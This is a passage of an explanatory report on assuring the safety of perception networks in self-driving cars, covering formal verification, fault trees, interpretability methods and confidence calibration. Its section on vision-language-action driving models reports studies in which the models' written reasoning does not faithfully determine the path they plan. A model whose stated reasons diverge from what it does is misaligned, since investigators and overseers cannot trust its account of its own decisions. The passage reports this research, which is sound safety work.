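| Small vision transformers | 2025 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| German traffic signs | 2025 | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | 2025 | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
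| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 2025 | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 2025 | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Verification tools are improving fast. The winning tool solved 129 of the CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026, with 100 seconds for each problem. The networks have up to 3.8 million parameters, and the proposers had already removed the images that a basic method could verify.

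A proof can be possible even for a large network. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, yet the tool solved all 18 problems. But some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than allowing the whole image to change.

The Collins Aerospace network has about as many input values as SMIRK's, but all six of its results are counterexamples. A counterexample needs only one bad input, while a proof must cover every input in the set, so these results don't show that provers can handle images of that size. The traffic-sign results show instead that a prover cannot establish robustness that a network doesn't have.

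The YOLO problems are the closest to SMIRK. They use an older YOLO version with a much smaller backbone and images reduced to 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth of the data in a SMIRK image. The property requires at least one box to predict the same object with a score above a threshold under any small change to the image. Proving this would rule out a missed pedestrian within the tested neighbourhood, but it would allow extra boxes that cause ghost braking. The property also applies to the network's raw output, before the program removes duplicate boxes.

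Another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs on these 72 problems. For larger networks, though, it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV also handles segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel.

### Training a network for proof

Developers can train networks in ways that make proofs easier, but these networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list results for six of them. One sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes and gets 83.5% right, while ordinary networks get well over 90%. With ε = 2/255, the prover confirmed that the network was both correct and robust for 66.0% of the photographs. For a similar network trained for ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the confirmed share to 35.5%.

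The confirmed share depends on the prover as well as the network. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its confirmed share was lower, at 60.3%. The prover ran out of time on 14.3% of photographs for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unsolved cases were robust, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of photographs and the narrower one on 72.6%.

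### Mistakes in the prover

A proof is unreliable if the prover contains bugs. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19. When the organisers allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. They also included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. One other tool wrongly reported proofs for 12 of these, and another for 18.

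The best tools make far fewer mistakes. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck, compared with 94 for the fourth-placed tool. The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Many provers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 2025 the organisers found images that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A car's chip may also round differently, or run a compressed version of the network, so a proof about the developers' copy may not apply to the one in the car. Some provers can account for rounding, but they have to model the arithmetic the car uses.

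### Aircraft have five numbers, pedestrians have pixels

The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can therefore write requirements over ranges of meaningful quantities, and a proof covers every situation in those ranges. Early provers took from seconds to days to check these requirements, and never finished some of the problems. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, without anyone having to interpret the networks' weights.

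This is strong evidence that opacity alone does not prevent verification. The same approach fails for a pedestrian detector because a prover needs a mathematical description of the set X. Here X would contain every image showing a pedestrian within 50 metres, and the requirement would be that the output contains a box around that person. Nobody can describe X mathematically, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values.

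Engineers cannot write a full requirement for detecting pedestrians. Without one, a reviewer could still spot bad logic in a readable component, but a prover checks only the property someone has written down. A network's opacity therefore matters most in such cases.

Local robustness is a poor substitute for that requirement. A network that reported a pedestrian in every image would pass every robustness check around pictures of pedestrians, and the car would brake constantly. Each proof also covers few of the changes that occur on a road. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 120. If the person's outline shifts by one pixel in the camera's next image, a tenth of a second later, some values along the edge change by 80 levels. ε typically allows a change of only a few levels, so the proof doesn't cover that image.

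Engineers could run the prover on a random sample of images and estimate how often the network is robust. Each test would then cover a small neighbourhood around an image instead of the image alone, but any conclusion about pedestrians outside the sample would still be statistical.

### Proofs about changes to the scene

One way to cover more realistic changes is to vary the scene instead of letting each pixel vary separately. Brightness is a simple case. If t is a number between −30 and 30, engineers can define a set of images

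x = x₀ + t

in which every value shifts by the same amount. The prover now has only one unknown, although each pixel can change by 30 levels. Such a proof could rule out failures like the wrong turn that Pei and colleagues found on a slightly darker image. But it assumes that darkness lowers every value equally. At dusk, shadows also lengthen, headlights come on and the camera produces more noise.

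Camera movement is harder to describe. The MetaRoom problems in the competition use a detailed three-dimensional model of indoor scenes to calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves. The prover then checks every image within those limits, including many that no camera movement would produce, which makes the proof harder than necessary. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 such problems and refuted five.

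The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that range, covering one metre along one axis would take 50,000 proofs for one scene and one camera angle. SMIRK's car can travel two metres between images. The method also assumes that the three-dimensional model is accurate and that nothing else in the scene changes.

### Proofs through an image generator

A more ambitious approach places a generative model, a network that produces images, in front of the network under study. The prover treats the two as one network. Like ACAS Xu, this combined network takes as input a few numbers that describe a scene, and the generative model turns those numbers into pixels.

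A set of competition problems called cGAN does this for a vehicle ahead of a car. The generator takes the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The prover checks whether this estimate stays close to the input distance for small ranges of all five numbers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems, proving nine and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

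Another set of problems concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. Several tools solved all 60, proving 59 and refuting one. These proofs show that the network's output stays close to that of a simple formula, which is much easier to analyse.

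With a generator, engineers can write a requirement about a scene. For example, a pedestrian detector might be required to produce a box for a pedestrian at every distance up to 50 metres and in every pose the generator can produce. But a proof that the network meets this requirement is only as relevant to real roads as the generator's images are, and it depends on two assumptions.

First, the images must match their descriptions. If the generator shows a vehicle at 25 metres when the input specifies 20, the prover checks the wrong requirement. The generator is itself a trained network, which engineers can't check by reading it, so they have to test on examples whether its images match.

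Second, the generator must be able to produce every kind of image that matters. Five inputs can describe only a very limited range of scenes, and in the taxiway problems, two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 represent all variation in the surroundings. More inputs would allow more variety but also make the proof harder. Even a much larger generator might never produce a pedestrian in reflective strips if its training images contained none. The proof could then succeed for every pedestrian the generator can produce, while the detector still misses a road worker in reflective strips at night.

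## Incomprehensible behaviour and the search for causes of error

When a prover finds a counterexample or a perception network misses a pedestrian on a test drive, engineers need to know the cause to prevent further failures, but they often can't find it. Willers and colleagues list this "incomprehensible behaviour", the inability to explain exactly how a DNN reaches a decision, as one of nine safety concerns. People can hardly derive a causal relation between the pixel values and the output, so finding weaknesses and causes of failure is difficult and sometimes infeasible. Abrecht and colleagues, who expanded the list to fourteen concerns, call the problem "incomprehensibility". They add that it limits what engineers can argue about sources of error in a safety case and reduces evaluation mostly to statistical tests.

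### Does incomprehensibility cause errors?

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, list five insufficiencies of DNNs: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. They define an insufficiency as a latent weakness that can cause an error when the network receives triggering data. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) likewise lists lack of transparency among the limitations that make DNNs a potential source of malfunctions.

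For Willers and colleagues, a safety concern can be either the direct root of a functional insufficiency or a black-box-like characteristic that makes safety hard to assess.

Lack of explainability better fits the second kind of concern in Willers and colleagues' definition. It isn't a functional insufficiency in ISO's sense because, unlike brittleness, which a printed patch on a stop sign can expose, it has no triggering conditions. If a perception network and a readable program gave the same output for every possible image, they would miss exactly the same pedestrians. No coat, weather or camera angle could cause an error in the network but not in the program, even though only the network would lack explainability.

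Opacity can still lead to accidents, because engineers would have found and corrected the same flaw in a readable program before release. But it does so by making flaws harder for engineers to find, not by changing how the network responds to a scene. A lost test report could have the same effect, and nobody would call it a reason why the network misses pedestrians.

Abrecht and colleagues later narrowed the definition of a safety concern to a source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN. Taken literally, the new definition would exclude incomprehensibility from their list of safety concerns. They keep it because it limits the safety argument, which was a valid reason for inclusion under the older definition.

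The classification affects how engineers judge a remedy. They can measure improvements in robustness by counting missed detections in fog. A method for explaining networks may be worth using even if it changes no outputs, as long as it helps engineers find a flaw they would otherwise have overlooked. Willers and colleagues list possible remedies for each concern. They name five for brittleness but only one for incomprehensible behaviour, "grey-box" methods, which reveal part of what happens inside the network.

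### Looking for triggering conditions

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, and then estimate how likely the resulting hazards are. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard's suggested methods to a program that plans a car's path. These methods include analysing the requirements, the ODD and its scenarios, the dependencies between functions, and experience from the field.

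All these methods start from things people can name. That suits a planner, which works with positions and speeds. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) goes further and turns triggering conditions such as "occlusion" or "narrow passage" into layouts of objects in a simulator. It deliberately describes the scene in symbolic coordinates instead of rendered images, which leaves out most of the input to a camera network.

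Suppose a test car fails to detect a man with an umbrella who steps out of a bus shelter on a rainy evening. The umbrella, the rain, the low light and the shelter all affect the image. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a triggering condition must affect the system's input, but not every condition that affects the input is a trigger. An obstacle's colour, for example, may or may not have caused a particular detection failure.

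Four conditions can combine in 15 ways, not counting the case where all are absent. Engineers can simulate every combination. If the network misses the man only when both the umbrella and the shelter are present, they can record "umbrella in front of a bus shelter" as a triggering condition and collect more data on it.

This is useful, but it may not describe what the network responded to. Perhaps the umbrella and the roof of the shelter formed a long dark edge above the man's head, and the network treats such edges as part of a building. The recorded condition is then too broad, because the network would have detected him under a pale umbrella. It is also too narrow, because the network might miss a man carrying a ladder, and nobody would look for that case under "umbrella".

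### The missed pedestrian in a fault tree

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event and divides it into possible causes, then divides those causes further until it reaches events whose probability engineers know or can estimate. Part of a tree for a car like SMIRK's might look like this:

- **The car does not brake for the man.**
  - The radar raises no alert.
  - The perception network's output has no box for him.
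    - A memory fault has corrupted a weight.
    - A mistake in the image-resizing code has cut him out of the picture.
    - The network is intact but does not detect him.
  - A later check rejects the box.
  - The brakes do not respond.

Engineers can investigate the memory fault further by looking at the type of chip, its failure rate and its error correction. They can trace the resizing mistake to the faulty line of code. If the network is intact but does not detect the man, they can go one more step and find that the best box for him scored 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

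Engineers can calculate how much each activation in the last layer contributed to a network output of 0.41, and how much each activation in the layer before contributed to those. But "neuron 4,117 had a low value" is not a useful entry in a fault tree, because engineers do not know which situations on the road produce the low value, how often those situations occur, or whether the value should have been higher. They therefore enter the whole network as a single event with a measured failure rate.

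Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply such rates to patterns of errors over time. They place these patterns in the fault tree and derive an upper limit on how often each may occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one such pattern for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, a program that follows objects from one image to the next, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

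Suppose the network misses the vehicle in 7% of images. If the misses were independent, the probability of fourteen in a row would be

0.07¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁷

which is negligible. But if one stopped vehicle in 10,000 has some feature that makes the network miss it in every image, the probability is at least 10⁻⁴, more than a trillion times higher. Engineers can detect such persistent misses by recording whole approaches instead of single images. They would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to support a rate below one in 10,000, and a failure would still not tell them what the feature was.

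### Weaknesses that two networks share

Fault trees often contain safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs. In a common cause analysis, engineers look for a single event that could defeat several of these safeguards at once. Two computers, for example, might share a power supply or run the same software.

Engineers can check whether two pedestrian-detection networks share training images, labels or pre-trained layers, but they can't tell by inspection whether both have learned to rely on the same cue. Suppose each network misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss 0.01% of pedestrians. But if both detect pedestrians only by their legs, and 0.5% of pedestrians have their legs hidden, both would miss at least 0.5%, fifty times as many.

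Counting how often both networks miss the same person in the test images would reveal this weakness if the test set has enough people with hidden legs. It wouldn't reveal a shared weakness that no test image triggers. Training the networks on different data makes shared flaws less likely, though both may still learn the same shortcut from ordinary traffic. Willers and colleagues list common cause analysis and fault tree analysis among the methods that incomprehensible behaviour impedes.

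### Retraining without a confirmed cause

The usual response to the missed man would be to add pictures of people with umbrellas at bus shelters and retrain the network. If the new network detects him, it may have learned that people carry umbrellas. It may instead have learned that bus shelters in the rain usually have someone standing in front of them, so the car could brake for an empty shelter. Or the man's score may have risen from 0.41 to 0.52 for reasons unrelated to umbrellas, and the score for a slightly different picture of him would still fall below the threshold.

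Engineers can't check this fix by reading the changed weights, as they could check a corrected line in the image-resizing code. They have to test it on more pictures, such as umbrellas away from shelters, empty shelters and people with ladders. To choose these pictures, they need a theory of what went wrong, which the fault tree didn't give them. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes the debugging of end-to-end driving models as expensive cycles of data selection and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses".

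### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

where y is the score for "pedestrian" and xᵢ is one pixel value. A large sᵢ means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. For a missed pedestrian, engineers can calculate the map for the box that should have scored highest.

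Sämann and colleagues explain that such a map might show that the network detects pedestrians from only part of the body. Engineers could then predict that the network will miss people when something hides that part, and so identify a triggering condition before it causes a failure on the road.

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether explanations of this kind help people notice that a classifier relies on a bad cue. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of the photographs influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

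The cue in this experiment was easy to recognise once the map highlighted it. Networks also pick up such cues without anyone planting them. Abrecht and colleagues cite a case in which a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey. A map that highlighted the guitar would explain that mistake well, but one that highlighted the outline of the man with the umbrella would leave engineers unsure whether the shape, the contrast or the texture mattered. Motzkus and Bernhard note that saliency maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent, and that they highlight only the most prominent of several factors.

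Some maps depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method, did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. An engineer who saw a neat outline of a pedestrian in such a map might conclude that the network had recognised the body, although a network with random weights could produce a similar picture.

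Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Willers and colleagues expect grey-box methods to make test results more meaningful, but they do not expect them to make an analytical safety evaluation possible. They add that developers would first have to show that the methods are trustworthy.

### Tying a network's activations to human concepts

Engineers could check a network's reasoning more directly if they knew which activations stood for "leg" or "head". In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) propose finding such concepts inside a trained network and using them as a vocabulary for requirements.

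Their method, concept embedding analysis, looks for a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept. In simplified form, it calculates

c = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations for part of an image, and w and b are numbers that the engineers train on pictures with and without the concept. The network's own weights stay the same. If c is high when the concept is present and low otherwise, the layer contains information about it.

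If engineers could identify enough of the concepts a network uses, they could write rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" and check them with a prover or a test program. If the network broke a rule, they could retrain it with counterexamples or with a penalty for violations. They could also split the network at a layer whose concepts they understood and assess each part separately.

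Schwalbe and Schels tried the first step on a small network that sorts German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. They looked for the digits on speed-limit signs, because a network that reads speed limits should distinguish digits. The analysis had to cover a patch of the image large enough to contain a whole digit, since the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

They compared the area where the method located a digit with the digit's true area, using an overlap ratio like the one used to remove duplicate boxes. A perfect match scores 1. For the digit 3, the best version scored 0.47 on average. The same version scored only 0.09 without a preliminary training step, in which w learned to separate patches with the digit from patches without it. The network therefore contained some information about the digit, but how well engineers could locate it depended heavily on the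 search method.

The experiment shows that the idea can work in a simple case. Traffic signs are flat and standardised, and a 3 looks much the same on all of them, whereas legs vary far more. Engineers also have to train the detector for "leg" on labelled pictures, so it may fail on unusual legs just as the network does. Finding a concept doesn't establish that the network uses it, so Schwalbe and Schels suggest measuring how much the final output changes when the activations move in the direction w.

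*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) extends the approach to two modern object detectors and to rules about partly hidden pedestrians, such as "limbs usually belong to a person". Fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the concept detector gives "limb" a value of 0.9 in some part of the image, while the network's output gives "person" only 0.2. One common version of fuzzy logic then scores the rule as

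min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.3

This low score would flag a possible missed pedestrian, even without a label for the image. It would also show engineers that the information was inside the network but was lost before the output, which the fault tree could not show. If the network had not detected the limb at all, the rule would raise no alarm.

### Changing a feature to see what it does

With sparse autoencoders, engineers do not have to choose the concepts in advance, but people still have to name the resulting features, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) points out that such names rest on correlation. If a feature responds most strongly to twenty pictures of cyclists in helmets, it could stand for the helmet, the bicycle or the road. The paper proposes artificially activating the feature while the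 vision network processes a blank white image, and having a connected language model describe the image. Because the image is blank, the description has to come from the feature.

Researchers have begun to use interventions of this kind on driving models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* edited camera images, for example by adding a stop sign or changing a traffic light, and found features that responded consistently. Raising or lowering single features made the planned path shift sideways, curve or slow in predictable ways. This is much better evidence than a label, because it connects a feature to both the scene and the car's behaviour.

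The high accuracy in recovering the intended route is weaker evidence of understanding, because the route instruction is one of the model's inputs. Another experiment in the paper is more informative about causes of error. It combined 9,000 images with different route instructions and records of the car's past motion, and measured what made the features vary. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining variation, roughly two thirds, did not depend on the image.

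Some of that is reasonable, since a driver's plan also depends on speed and route. But past motion is a known shortcut in driving models. A car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so a model can score well on recorded drives without relying much on the reason for braking. Engineers who see this in the features can test whether the model still brakes when the car has been moving at a steady speed.

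Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders to correct errors as well as explain them. They looked for features associated with bad decisions in several end-to-end models and suppressed those features without retraining the models. This improved measures of collision avoidance, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. If suppressing one feature removes a group of errors, engineers have good evidence that the feature helped cause them. They would still have to check that suppressing it doesn't cause other errors, because average performance can improve even when new failures appear.

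### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some driving models write out their reasons before they produce a path, and reading these reasons would be the simplest way to learn the cause of an error. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its path. An investigator who uses the reasoning to find the cause of an error needs it to be faithful.

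Manalu and colleagues, who found that editing the reasoning moved the path only a little, also compared unedited reasoning with the path that followed it. The reasoning from Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 described a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, but the path ended on that side in only 71 of them, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The measure is rather crude, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right may still end up further to the right. But the typical end points of "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart, so the described direction gave almost no information about where the path would end.

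In another model, AutoVLA, the path ended on the side stated in the model's text in 187 of 202 scenes. However, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path more than changing the text's meaning did. A model's path can therefore match its text without being determined by it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes driving models in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

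Objects were also erased from the camera images, such as a truck that appeared in the model's output as the reason for moving over. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in that reasoning.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result for Alpamayo-1.5. When they replaced its reasoning with contradictory instructions, its path did not change at all. This test covered a single scene, so it deserves less weight than the modest average effect that Manalu and colleagues found over a large set of driving events. In their main experiment, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have moved if the light had been red. Models that answered well did not tend to predict better paths (the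 correlation was about −0.1), though 13 models is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

Training can widen the gap between the reasoning a model writes and the path it plans. Foutter and colleagues tested an Alpamayo model on 200 driving samples before and after additional training that rewarded accurate paths. After the training, the model often planned a better path even where its reasoning was no better or had become worse. They then trained a model with rewards for consistency between the scene, each step of the reasoning and the path. It responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to rare situations that the researchers had edited into images. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it, because a model can write consistent reasons and still compute its path in another way.

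*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving the written statements a fixed role. One model writes a list of facts, such as the distance to a red light's stop line or the position of other road users. A separate driving network proposes 32 paths. Ordinary rules then remove any path that conflicts with the facts, for instance by crossing the stop line. If this check changes the car's path, engineers can see which statement caused the change.

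The statements were often wrong. In real scenes, the model missed about a third of red lights and described the road as clear in about one in five cases where the car had to stop. The check raised the driving score by 2.4 points on a difficult benchmark. Compared with a control that changed the path in the same images without using the facts, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. With perfectly accurate facts, the gain over such a control was 3.6 points and statistically significant. The check can therefore reliably explain its own interventions, but why the driving network proposed those 32 paths remains hidden.

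### Is measured performance enough?

One could argue that safety doesn't require explanations, given how unreliable they are. Human drivers get a licence by passing a test that doesn't examine how their brains make decisions, and Waymo's record shows that cars whose networks people can't interpret can crash far less often than human drivers. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's limits on error patterns turn this idea into requirements that developers can check by measurement. Better measurement can also replace some explanation. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) evaluates 44 pedestrian detectors by sorting their errors into categories, because missing a person directly in front of the car matters more than missing one in a distant crowd. Developers can sort errors this way without knowing what caused them.

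Abrecht and colleagues, by contrast, hold that safety standards require engineers to understand a function's insufficiencies, and that in a safety case, developers should identify sources of error and argue that they have dealt with them. A failure rate doesn't identify these sources. It also gives little information about how the network handles situations too rare to appear in the sample, whether a second network shares the weakness, or how the next version of the software will behave.

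The argument from performance is convincing for errors that are common enough to measure. If a network misses 2% of pedestrians at dusk, developers can find this in testing, restrict the car's use at dusk and test again. The argument is much weaker for the rare errors that determine whether a driverless car is acceptable, because developers cannot collect enough of them before release. The comparison with human drivers is also weak, because examiners know from long experience how people tend to fail, and one driver's mistakes do not appear in a million cars at once.

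For most safety work, an explanation that correctly predicts new failures would be enough. Engineers would not have to read every weight, which Willers and colleagues considered scarcely possible in the foreseeable future. If they suspect that the network missed the man because of the dark edge above his head, they can predict that it will also miss a man with a ladder and detect one with a pale umbrella. They can stage both scenes in an afternoon. If the predictions hold, they have found a triggering condition that covers more than the original accident. A saliency map, a concept or a model's written reasoning is useful if it suggests such a test, even if the explanation later turns out to be wrong.

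## Unreliable confidence scores

A car could cope with some unexplained errors if its perception network gave a reliable warning whenever its output was doubtful. The network's confidence scores may not provide this warning, because ordinary training does not guarantee that they match how often detections are correct. The best box for the man with the umbrella scored 0.41. Dropping it would be reckless if 41% of boxes with this score contained pedestrians, but the true share could be 10% or 70%. Willers and colleagues list unreliable confidence information as a separate safety concern.

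### What the car does with a score

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car whose network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way. The car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. It could also slow down, and Willers and colleagues mention an emergency manoeuvre or a handover to the driver. All these responses fail if the score is high when it should be low. Suppose the network gives "empty road" a confidence of 0.95 while the radar reports an object. A program that follows the more confident source will ignore the radar, even if the network is right in only 80% of such cases.

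Scores also determine which boxes the car acts on. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the best threshold from the number of false alarms, λ, that developers would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs the equivalent of λp. The car should therefore keep the box if

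1 − p ≤ λp, or p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 10 the threshold is about 0.091, so the rule would keep the man's box by a wide margin. But the rule depends on accurate probabilities. In photographs taken in fog, 17% of the boxes near this threshold contained real objects, rather than the expected 9.1%, so a car that followed the rule would drop some boxes it should keep.

No score can help with an object for which the network produces no box at all.

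### From raw scores to calibration

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^zₖ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

where zₖ is the raw score for class k and K is the number of classes. If "pedestrian" has a raw score of 4 and "lamp post" has 1, softmax gives the pedestrian e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95. Many detectors, including recent YOLO versions, instead apply a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to each class separately. That is the same as a softmax between the class and an alternative whose raw score is always zero.

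The results look like probabilities, but they are only rescaled raw scores. A network is calibrated if they also match how often it is right:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p

If a detector's confidence scores are reliable, 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 should be correct. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object sufficiently.

The most common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

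ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where bin m contains nₘ of the n predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 detections at confidence 0.95, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.60, of which 60 are correct. The first gap is 0.15 and the second is zero, so

ECE = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075

The average does not show that the network is overconfident in the predictions the car would rely on most. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, would be 0.15.

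Willers and colleagues warn that both measures depend heavily on the number of bins. If 75 of the detections at 0.60 had been correct, the second gap would also be 0.15, and so would the ECE. But if all 200 detections were in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.775, and the ECE would be zero.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a network's confidence scores useful. If 70% of a detector's boxes are correct, it can get a perfect ECE by giving every box a score of 0.70, but those scores would not help the car decide which boxes to trust.

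### Why training produces overconfidence

The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99, so training keeps raising the confidence even after the network classifies an image correctly. A large network can get nearly all its training images right, so high confidence is justified on those images. It makes more mistakes on new images, but its confidence often stays high.

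Guo and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2017. On photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer network, although the deeper network was more accurate. They also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be more overconfident, but did not prove that depth or width was the cause. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, which means the network's confidence scores became less reliable even as it classified more images correctly.

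Another cause is the fixed list of classes. Abrecht and colleagues point out that softmax assumes a closed world in which every object belongs to one of the listed classes, whereas a road is an open one. Suppose the list contains only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", and the camera sees a loose horse. The raw scores might be −10, −13 and −13, which are all very low. But softmax depends only on the differences between them, so "pedestrian" gets

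1/(1 + 2e⁻³) ≈ 0.91

Raw scores of 10, 7 and 7 would give the same result, so softmax has discarded the one sign that the horse fits none of the classes. Separate sigmoids avoid this because all three scores can be close to zero, but the program then drops the box, and the horse is missing from the output.

### Why a ReLU network is confident far from its data

Networks that use ReLU have a more basic flaw, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved as a theorem. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The softmax confidence in some class then approaches 1, however little the input resembles the training data. The proof has four steps:

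1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every neuron is either on or off throughout, so the network reduces to a linear formula, and class k has the raw score vₖ · x + aₖ.
2. As α grows, the input αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. The input therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
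3. In that last region, the raw score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax gives the leading class 1/(1 + Σ e^−lead), with one term for each other class. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

For two classes and a lead of 0.3α, the confidence is 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold for a normally trained network.

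Multiplying an image by α makes every pixel brighter. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to cameras, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test what happens within the limits, they scaled each of a set of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. Four normally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images.

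Another of their results is more relevant to driving, because a car's camera rarely produces pure noise. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, such as animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on the kind of photographs it was trained on.

The flaw depends on the type of function the network computes. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which compute each raw score from the distances between the input and the training examples. Far from all the examples, these scores approach zero, so every class gets about the same probability.

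### Uncertainty in the image and in the network

A single score also mixes different kinds of uncertainty. *Data uncertainty* (aleatoric) comes from the image. If motion blur has smeared a distant figure so badly that nobody can tell whether it is a person or a post, more training images would not help. *Model uncertainty* (epistemic) comes from gaps in what the network has learned. A road worker in reflective strips may be clear in the image but unlike anyone in the training set, and more training images would help.

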